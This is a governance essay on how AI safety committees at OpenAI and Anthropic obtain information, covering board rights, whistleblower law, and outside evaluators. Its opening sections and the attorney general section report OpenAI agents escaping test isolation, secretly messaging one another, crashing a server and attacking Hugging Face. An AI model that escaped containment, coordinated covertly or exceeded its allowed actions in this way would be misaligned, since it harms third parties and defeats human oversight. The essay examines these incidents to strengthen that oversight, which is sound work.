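The route on paper starts with an evaluation of a model that the company wants to use or release. In 2026 the most important warnings came from accidents during the testing itself. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who criticised OpenAI's restructuring, assembled the sequence from the company's own disclosures and press reports:

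- From 12 May, agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board. A team noticed some of this in May but did not understand its significance.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.
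- After the attack, about a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to the police.

No committee could have learned about the attack from managers who did not know about it. But employees knew about the earlier events and had judged them minor. A committee member who heard in June that isolated agents had been writing to each other might have asked how they did it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

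OpenAI has since built a much faster alert system, but its alerts go to teams below the committee. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated monitors that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If these teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

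Part-time directors cannot work at that speed. They could instead ask for regular counts of the alerts, the alerts that the teams dismissed, and the dismissals that turned out to be wrong. If the teams dismissed 400 alerts in a quarter, a specialist could recheck 40 chosen at random. The decision of 27 June was a dismissal of this kind, and such a check might have found it.

### The memorandum with California's attorney general

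OpenAI's committee has firmer rights than the company's own documents give it. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. OpenAI recorded them in a memorandum of understanding with California and in a similar Delaware statement. Several affect what the committee can find out:

- The committee oversees and reviews the company's safety and security processes, and a contract gives it a right of approval over the company's actions in this area.
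- Its chair, Zico Kolter, can observe the commercial board's meetings.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- Leaders of the nonprofit and the company meet the attorney general's office regularly, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

Kolter's observer rights let him compare what managers tell the commercial board about a launch with what they tell his committee. For example, they might tell the board that a model will certainly ship in May but tell the committee that they will wait for the tests. Observing the board would not alert him to a problem that managers bring to neither body.

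Delaware law lets a company's directors inspect its books and records for purposes reasonably related to their duties. Kolter is not a director of the commercial company, so his access depends on the rights OpenAI has agreed to give him. The three original committee members who also sit on the commercial board do have the right of inspection, which gives them the strongest claim to the documents even though they have the greatest conflict of interest.

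The largest gap in the memorandum is the lack of a clear duty to volunteer bad news. Not For Private Gain lists no concession that sets a time limit for telling the committee about an incident or guarantees it the raw results of a test. The contract establishing the right of approval is also secret, and OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Managers might treat resuming an evaluation three days after a server crash as such a decision, or as ordinary research. If they classify it as research, the committee may never learn that there was anything to approve.

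### What Anthropic must tell its board and trust

Anthropic must notify its Long-Term Benefit Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, such as a merger. This duty would not cover a finding of three escapes in 200 runs, so it does little to help trustees learn about a doubtful launch.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has much the same role as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is another way for information to reach the board. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The officer was to update the board regularly on substantial breaches of the policy and on overall trends. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As at OpenAI, the board could question these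 decisions but heard about them from the people who had made them.

Anthropic's directors, including both members of its safety and risk committee, have the same right of inspection under Delaware law as OpenAI's commercial directors, so they could demand the transcripts of the three escapes. Trustees are not directors, so they mostly depend on what Anthropic has agreed to tell them and what the directors they appoint choose to pass on. Trustees can ask for an external review of a risk report, but the report will already have been published, so the review would come late for a launch two weeks away.

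OpenAI explains more clearly to outsiders who can stop a release, but Anthropic's board committee probably has the stronger legal claim to documents. Neither company has published a rule that a committee must see a failed test result before the related launch. Such a rule would be more useful in the imaginary case than any other right compared here, and it would be among the easiest to write.

### Kolter's testimony

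In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether his committee had ever delayed a model's release. He answered the question six months later in court, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned a charitable mission in order to enrich insiders.

Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript of 12 May 2026, in which Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

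This is the best public evidence that a committee at a frontier developer does more than listen. The committee had been overseeing releases for about 20 months, so the formal requests came on average once every ten months. Asking for data was apparently the more common form of challenge, which makes sense because a member who asks for another 300 runs only has to say that she can't decide yet. She doesn't have to accuse anyone of recklessness or prove that the model is unsafe.

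Requests for missing information may also improve later reports. If an incomplete report delays a product team by a week, the team has a good reason to send a complete one next time. This works only for omissions the committee notices. Members will notice if a report doesn't give the number of runs, but are unlikely to notice if it omits a message board they have never heard of.

The testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee. In the passage quoted in Not For Private Gain, Kolter did not say which models were delayed, why, or for how long. A delay could be a day's wait for a missing table or two months of new safety work. It is also unclear whether the extra data ever changed anyone's mind. The absence of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked for delays only when waiting was easy for them.

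Staffing shows how much the committee depends on the company it oversees. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge. All of them work for the company. As of September 2026, there was no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone whose job was to support the committee's oversight.

The court testimony was given on 12 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents began exchanging messages on their improvised message board that same day. A committee that was asking for more data about releases, and getting it, may have known nothing about what was happening in training.

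### What OpenAI's directors were not told in 2023

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had full formal power, but they complained about the information they received. Some later described what they thought they had missed.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was one of these directors, gave several examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

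Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman told the board in late 2022 that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The directors heard about the test from an employee after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

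The two episodes need different remedies. The directors knew about the three additions, so requesting documents was enough to correct what they had heard. They did not know about the Indian test, so they could not have asked for its approval papers. They could have learned of it only through a duty to report it or an employee willing to speak up.

WilmerHale, the law firm that OpenAI later hired to review the dismissal, accepted part of this account but did not endorse the decision. It held dozens of interviews, examined more than 30,000 documents, and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The lawyers also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance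 to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with Toner's examples.

The two sides still disagree about how much the omissions mattered. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied to Toner in *The Economist* that ChatGPT began as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That may explain why managers saw nothing to report, but it also shows the danger of letting them decide what to tell the board, since ChatGPT changed OpenAI so much. OpenAI said that Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund and had held it temporarily.

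The dispute came up again at the Musk trial. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati said in video testimony that Altman did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Courthouse News reported that former directors and an employee had raised concerns about the company's safety processes.

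A board can fix an omission problem without first deciding whether the omission was deliberate. If a chief executive forgets to mention a skipped approval, the directors know as little as if he had hidden it. A rule that every skipped approval must be reported to the board within two days would cover both cases, and the directors could check whether a notice arrived instead of arguing about his character.

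The directors also disclosed too little. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid but gave no examples, so employees and investors had to choose between a vague accusation and a chief executive they knew. A committee that stops a launch should probably prepare a short explanation it can share with staff.

### Why a tougher board may learn less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, offers a general explanation for managers' reluctance to inform their boards, using a mathematical model of a board that both advises and monitors a chief executive.

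In the model, the chief executive knows things about the company that the board does not, and he prefers to run it his own way. If he shares what he knows, the board gives him better advice. But it also becomes better at spotting plans that serve him more than the shareholders, and may overrule him. A more independent board monitors him more closely, so he has more to lose by sharing. If the board is independent enough, he keeps the information to himself, and the board both advises and monitors less well. Shareholders can then be better off with a friendlier board.

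In an example with invented numbers, a chief executive is deciding whether to tell the board about a doubt over his plan. The board's advice is worth 10 to him, but he would lose 40 if the board stopped the plan. A friendly board that heard about the doubt would stop the plan 10% of the time, an average loss of 4, so he gains 6 by telling it. A tough board would stop the plan half the time, an average loss of 20, so he would lose 10 by telling it and says nothing. If neither board would stop a plan it had no doubts about, the friendly board stops one doubtful plan in ten and the tough board stops none, because it never hears about the doubts.

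The model fits AI poorly in one important respect, because a safety committee mostly monitors and gives little advice that a chief executive would miss. Applied directly, the model would support putting his friends on the risk committee. But if the committee's advice is worth nothing to him, he has no reason in the model to inform even friendly members. Appointing friendlier members would then deprive the public of a challenge to him without gaining it any information.

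Adams and Ferreira also consider countries such as Germany, where a company's supervisory board is separate from its management board. They think independence is much less of a problem there, because the same people do not have to be both confidants and monitors. OpenAI's nonprofit committee is a little like a supervisory board, although the overlap between OpenAI's two boards makes the separation less clear.

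The model also omits a reason for a chief executive to be open. If an AI model later does serious harm, he will want to show that the committee saw the evidence and agreed to the launch. This would give him some protection in court and in the press, especially if the committee is independent. But it gives him a reason to be open only if he thinks that harm is fairly likely and that people will trace it to the launch. The executives whose judgement most needs checking are those who are sincerely confident in the AI model, and they will not expect this.

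### When outside directors help

Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas tested a related idea on real companies in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). Because companies normally choose their own directors, they used a change in the law that took away some of that choice. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress and the stock exchanges required listed American companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees, and the exchanges also required most of these companies to have independent majorities on their boards. Some companies already complied, but others had to add outside directors.

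The study covers 2000 to 2005. It treats a company as easier to learn about when more financial analysts followed it, their profit forecasts differed less, and those forecasts were closer to the actual result. It then examines changes in profits relative to assets, in market value relative to asset value, and in share returns.

Adding outside directors improved performance at companies where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get. It made little difference at the average company. This evidence is stronger than most comparisons of boards because a change in the law forced some companies to add outside directors. However, those companies may have differed from the rest in other ways, and many other rules changed in the same years.

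Frontier developers are clearly among the hardest companies for outsiders to understand, since even a specialist may need days with the raw records to judge one evaluation. The study therefore gives a reason to expect little from outside directors who join an AI company and rely on the board papers. It measures effects on profits and shareholders, so it does not show that these directors would make the models more dangerous.

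When information is hard for outsiders to obtain and assess, a company can appoint fewer outsiders or make the information easier for them to use. An AI risk committee can't sensibly have fewer outsiders, since it exists to provide a view from outside management. Making the information easier to use looks feasible. The study of industry experts on audit committees found that they helped most at companies that outsiders found hard to understand, which suggests that the right background makes such information considerably easier to assess. The deeper levels of access that a challenge requires would also help. Kolter could easily check a file that already contains the disputed runs, but a retired general who gets one slide may be unable to check the same launch.

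### Whether enforceable rights change the answer

The chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model can choose what to tell the board. If a law or contract required disclosure, the board could be tougher without hearing less, but how much tougher would depend on the chance of catching a manager who withholds something.

In the example above, telling the tough board left the chief executive 10 worse off. Suppose he would lose a further 100 if he withheld the doubt and the board found out, perhaps because it would halt the launch and dismiss him. He then does better to speak up if the chance of discovery is above 10%. The board is nearly certain to notice if a required report is missing, so giving it a right to the report solves the problem. But if two engineers expressed the doubt in a phone call, the chance of discovery might be 2%, and he still gains by keeping quiet.

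Enforceable rights to information work well for documents that the committee knows should exist, such as test results, transcripts, the Safety Advisory Group's reasons, and the list of skipped approvals. A right of approval strengthens them, because the committee can refuse to start its review until the file is complete. Kolter's many requests for data seem to have worked this way. These rights help much less with tests nobody ran, doubts nobody recorded, and incidents managers misunderstood. They might even make some records worse, if managers who expect the committee to read their messages start settling difficult questions by phone.

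Even a strong right to information can be hard to enforce. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. No court has yet tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to share information.

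A company has more reason to be guarded with a prosecutor than with its own oversight committee, so the dispute does not show that the company is as guarded with Kolter. His committee also has a quicker remedy than a lawsuit, since it can delay a release and the nonprofit can remove the company's directors. But Bonta is suing the nonprofit as well as the company. If the committee did not know about the 80 incidents, its rights were not enough to keep it informed; otherwise, it will have to explain what it did about them.

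The committee would be better informed if managers had to report certain events without being asked. The list could be short: any escape from a test environment, any safeguard that staff switched off, any evaluation they repeated after a bad result, and any objection from a member of the Safety Advisory Group. A two-day deadline would have brought the imaginary escapes to the committee well before the launch. But somebody would still have to recognise that an escape had happened. On 27 June the people who saw the activity thought it could continue, and a committee that heard only from their managers would have had no way to learn that anyone disagreed.

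## What members learn from employees, their own staff and outside evaluators

Committee members can get information without going through managers by talking to safety staff in private, questioning engineers, reading confidential reports, recruiting insiders, hiring their own analysts or engaging an outside evaluator. In June 2026, a committee might have learned in any of these ways whether somebody at OpenAI wanted the evaluations stopped. But an insider's account can be wrong or self-serving, and the insider can lose their job for giving it.

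### Private sessions with safety leads

In a private session, the committee talks to a senior employee, usually the head of safety, while the chief executive and other managers are out of the room. The New York Stock Exchange has a similar requirement for listed companies' audit committees, which must meet separately, from time to time, with managers, internal auditors and outside auditors.

The head of safety can give the committee opinions that rarely appear on slides, such as "I would have waited another week". In the chain of tester, adviser, executive and slide-writer, a doubt had a 41% chance of reaching the committee. A private talk with the adviser raises that to 64%, and one with the tester raises it to 80%.

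These sessions work best as a routine. Ten minutes after every meeting would attract no attention, but if the committee holds a session only when something seems wrong, everyone will guess that the head of safety has complained.

Sometimes the head of safety has nothing to add, perhaps because he approved the repair himself or never heard about the disputed runs. He may also give a one-sided account. If he has just lost an argument about his budget, for example, he might describe the engineers' 40 clean runs as a scandal when they had a decent reason for stopping there. Before acting on his complaint, the committee should raise the issue with the engineers without revealing who complained. If he says they reused old tasks, a member can ask them for the task list.

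### The right to question any employee

Suppose 12 people tested the repaired model and two doubt that the repair worked. If managers choose three testers for the committee to meet, they may well pick three who are satisfied, without meaning to hide anything. If the committee picks three testers at random, it has a 45% chance of meeting at least one doubter. If it picks five, the chance is 68%.

OpenAI gives some of its outside evaluators a much narrower right to speak with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the terms for Apollo Research, an evaluator that began a project at OpenAI in November. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. A committee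 member with only this right would have to tell managers whom she wanted to meet, which might discourage the employee from talking. By contrast, DeepMind Health's reviewers could question staff, and on paper Alphabet's risk committee has full access to employees.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, staff criticise each risk report in draft. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust together with those criticisms. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report. A director who reads the criticisms knows which claims to ask about and has many employees she could ask. But she receives them only after the executives have approved the report, and reports appear every three to six months, so the criticisms may have little to do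 with the next launch.

Direct questions from members can also confuse employees about who is in charge. If a director asks an engineer, "Could you run that again?", the engineer may treat it as an order and drop his other work. He may also think that a director's approval protects him when his manager disagrees. The committee can avoid most of this with a short written rule that individual members may ask for facts and documents, but only the full committee can order a test, through a named executive. Nobody should rely on a member's spoken permission to share secrets outside the company.

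### Confidential reports

Some employees will speak up only if they can do so anonymously. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn". Many signed it anonymously. The letter's demands included an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*.

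California turned part of this demand into law in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act (FindLaw, 2026) requires large frontier developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom the report accuses.

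The quarterly deadline is too slow for concerns raised just before a launch. If an engineer reports a concern two weeks ahead, there is only about a 15% chance that the next quarterly update comes before the launch. A company could pass on urgent reports immediately, but the law does not require it.

SB 53 may also leave out some of the people who oversee safety. It names the developer's directors as recipients of the reports. If the developer is OpenAI's commercial company, the law gives no right to the reports to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the nonprofit's board. They would have to rely on their rights as observers of the commercial board. Anthropic's trustees are not directors either, so the law may not cover them.

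Anthropic also has its own channel for reports that the company may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report anonymously or by name, and can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Every quarter, the board hears about all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If the company finds that a report is true and involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

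This is a reasonable design, but managers still decide whether a report is true and material, and the faster deadline applies only if they decide it is. The policy also does not require the board member who receives complaints about the officer to be independent, so that member could be the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

An engineer with doubts about the imaginary launch might find that neither channel fits. The model met the company's written criteria, so there may be no breach of policy to report. AIWI, an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that Anthropic's policy covers only suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to separate policies. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, while the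 engineer may only think that 40 runs are too few. A committee would hear more if employees could use its channel to raise any serious doubt about a safety decision, regardless of how much harm might result.

Audit law gives the committee more control over reports. SEC Rule 10A-3 requires the audit committee itself to set up the procedures for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. An AI risk committee could likewise receive every report directly, at the same time as the company. Some would be trivial complaints about colleagues, but one part-time assistant could sort them.

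Anonymity has limits too. If only four people ran a test, their manager can probably guess who wrote about it.

### Retaliation

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said they were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

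OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that the company referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. OpenAI did not say what the breach was, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

The researchers also wrote that they had dealt with outside groups "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", meaning the top executives (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). If so, they may have believed they had permission while the company's investigators believed they did not. A written rule on members' authority should prevent this kind of confusion.

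The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI addressed their letter to the board and the Safety and Security Committee, among others, after they had lost their jobs, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They feared that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because an engineer who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably avoid saying even things that are permitted.

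SB 53 gives some protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a covered employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues.

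But the provision protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, or covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. METR is not on this list. Kolter might not be either, since he is not a director of the company that employs OpenAI's engineers. A court would have to decide whether he has authority over them.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies further gaps. The law does not protect outside evaluators or contractors, though AI companies often use contractors to test models. Good faith is enough for an employee to use the anonymous channel, but she is protected from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for her belief. The government's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000. By Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its stock market filing, Anthropic's revenue was $35 billion in the year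 to September 2026, or about $10,000 every nine seconds. Damages from an employee's own lawsuit would cost a company more than the penalty.

A committee can protect its informants better than a fine can if the company needs its approval to dismiss them. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, says that a bank should dismiss its chief risk officer only with the approval of its board or risk committee. An AI company could apply the same rule to its head of safety and to anyone who has given the committee information in the past year. Somebody facing dismissal for real misconduct might file a report just to get this protection, so the committee would have to see the evidence and decide within days. It would also have to keep its list of informants secret, and managers would need to submit every proposed dismissal of safety staff so that they could not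 work out who was on the list.

### Insiders as members

A company can put a current employee on the committee instead of waiting for employees to come forward. That employee would know which tests staff argue about informally. There is precedent in Germany, where employees elect up to half the members of large companies' supervisory boards. But the employee would also work for the people she oversees, and she would not meet any standard of independence. Former employees are freer to object, though their knowledge soon goes out of date.

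Many employees own shares in the developer they work for, so as a group they are not a neutral check on its founders. At Anthropic, employees also hold a special class of shares that carry votes on certain matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. According to Zvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Giving an employee a committee seat might therefore add knowledge without adding much independence from the company.

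A committee with a single insider also depends on that one person's judgement. Suppose it relies on a former engineer who misses three in ten of the serious faults in safety reports. If it adds a second reader who misses just as many but makes unrelated mistakes, both would miss only about one fault in 11. Two people who learned the job in the same team would probably miss many of the same faults, so the second reader should come from somewhere else, such as a government testing body.

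The safety staff could also elect a nonvoting observer to attend the committee's meetings. Choosing a new observer each year would keep the observer's knowledge current and spare any one employee from being the permanent critic. The committee should ask the observer to leave when it discusses confidential reports, since a report may concern a colleague.

### A new member's year

A part-time member has little time to use even good sources. Suppose a new member can give the committee 30 days a year, or 240 hours. That year, the company plans four major releases and four small updates, and will decide four times whether employees may use a new model internally. That may be a modest workload for a frontier developer. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and four more versions of Opus by late October.

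| Work in the year | Hours if she does it all herself | Hours with staff |
|---|---|---|
| Six regular meetings, with a day's reading for each | 96 | 96 |
| Training and visits | 40 | 40 |
| Two long risk reports | 32 | 32 |
| Incidents and confidential reports | 24 | 24 |
| Four major releases | 80 | 32 |
| Four decisions on internal use | 40 | 12 |
| Four small updates | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 320 | 240 |

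On her own, she would need 40 days, but she has only 30. Each major release would take her 20 hours, half of it spent on a random sample of 30 transcripts. If she spread her 30 days evenly over the year, she would also have only about nine hours in any two weeks, less than the ten she needs for the sample alone.

With staff, a committee member could cut the time she spends reviewing a major release to eight hours. She would spend two hours on the staff's memo, two on the half-dozen transcripts they found most troubling, two talking privately with the head of safety and a tester, and two in the meeting. The staff would read all the transcripts, check whether the tests had changed since the last release, and design new ones. One member could look at the small updates first and bring only the unusual ones to the rest of the committee.

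A committee member who delegates work to her staff should still choose some of the questions herself, hear from people who disagree, and decide how to vote. If she delegates those tasks too, her staff are in effect doing the committee's job.

### Board 3.0 and the committee's own staff

The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon made a similar diagnosis of boards in general in *Board 3.0* (2019). In their account, boards once consisted mostly of the chief executive's advisers, and later of part-time independent directors who monitor him. They argue that these directors know too little about a complex company, have too few resources and gain too little from doing the job well.

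Gilson and Gordon model their remedy on private equity firms, which buy companies and put their own people on the boards. Those directors spend a great deal of time on each company, have analysts to test what managers tell them, and make money if the company does well. Gilson and Gordon would add a few similar directors to an ordinary board and leave the other directors' role unchanged. The new directors would review the company's strategy and performance with their own support staff, and the company would pay them largely in long-term stock.

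The time and the analysts would suit an AI risk committee well. A director who gave the job 100 days a year could read the samples herself and might still have time to talk to the testers. The stock would not suit the committee, because a member who owns shares may lose money by voting for a delay.

A better financial incentive is hard to find. Paying part of her fee only if nothing went wrong would do little to encourage careful review, because serious harm is rare. If one approval in 50 ended badly, a member who approved all 12 decisions in a year without reading anything would still have a 78% chance of a clean record. A fixed fee is probably best, with an outside specialist judging every year or two whether the committee asked sensible questions.

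Under Rule 10A-3, audit committees can hire lawyers and other advisers as they think necessary, without asking managers, and the company must provide the money the committee considers appropriate for this and for its own running costs. OpenAI's nonprofit is entitled only to what it "reasonably" needs, which is open to dispute. An analyst on loan from the company would also expect to return to it, perhaps to the team whose launch she had just criticised.

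Cost is not a good reason to refuse. Five analysts at $1 million each, including overheads, would cost about one seven-thousandth of Anthropic's annual revenue. Computing power for repeated tests would add to this, but the company already buys it on a huge scale.

The greater danger is that the analysts, and the members who rely on them, come to think like the company's staff. They would eat in the same canteen and use the same tools, and after two years they might also see a few escapes as normal. To guard against this, the committee could limit analysts to three or four years and recruit some from outside the industry. Once a year it could give an outside specialist the file on an old decision, without the committee's conclusion, and compare the specialist's conclusion with its own. Members need fixed terms for the same reason.

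### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

An outside evaluator can bring skills that a small staff lacks, and it has a reputation outside the company to protect. Whether it will give the committee bad news depends partly on who selects it, who pays it and who can dismiss it. Rule 10A-3 makes a listed company's audit committee directly responsible for selecting, paying and dismissing the auditor of its accounts, and for settling disagreements between the auditor and managers. At frontier developers, managers still choose most of the outside evaluators.

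Since April 2026, Anthropic has required the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports, and has allowed them to demand a review of all or part of a report. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must know how safety evaluations can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company, and the individuals may not have close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic also warns against using teams whose income and success depend entirely on it and similar companies.

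The trustees approve names that managers put forward, so they can reject a weak candidate but may never hear about a tougher one. The policy does not give them control over the reviewer's fee or dismissal. If the trustees don't request a review, Anthropic has to commission one only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, though the trustees can decide for themselves that the omissions are important.

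Outside opinions also arrive late. Reviewers receive a report up to a week after the board and trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so the trustees may wait 37 days for their comments. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and that it may later require this. That would be a considerable improvement, because the trustees must explicitly approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

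### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". These evaluators could serve as the external layer of checks in the White House accord. A risk committee might also learn a lot from them if they can speak to it freely.

Anthropic compares METR's evaluators at the company with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The largest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot remove them. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs adds in Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams with rotating members, whereas METR has six people at Anthropic.

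METR is fairly independent of AI companies because it takes no money from them. It relies on donations and on public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports (METR). Anthropic still has leverage over METR because it controls the access METR needs for its evaluations.

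Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, has closer commercial ties. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation, and Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). The sum is small for Accenture but could matter a great deal to Faculty.

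OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week pilot to examine OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

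Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but notes that none of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year. Mowshowitz also describes Goodfire's project as close to contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

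Even an evaluator that takes no company money may hold back to avoid losing access. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI in summer 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that their drafting, editing and redaction of the report were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

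There was so much material that they also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). A committee whose staff do the same should check some of the agents' work by hand.

Most of the public argument has been about what evaluators may publish. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control in early October 2026. Anthropic said this did not fairly describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports. Ten days later, Anthropic gave METR the right to publish without a veto. In a signed letter, more than 200 researchers have asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

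Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This may be defensible for a public report, since an employee can be mistaken. But a committee can hear what the public cannot, and its job is to find out whether the employee is right. It should therefore hear unconfirmed claims as well, labelled as unconfirmed.

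The simplest way to get this is for the committee itself to sign the contract with the evaluator. The contract could let the evaluator interview staff in private, as METR has asked developers to allow (Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). It could also require the evaluator to send drafts to the committee and managers on the same day, and bar managers from ending the work or cutting the fee without the committee's consent. The committee could still dismiss a bad evaluator, but it would have to record why.

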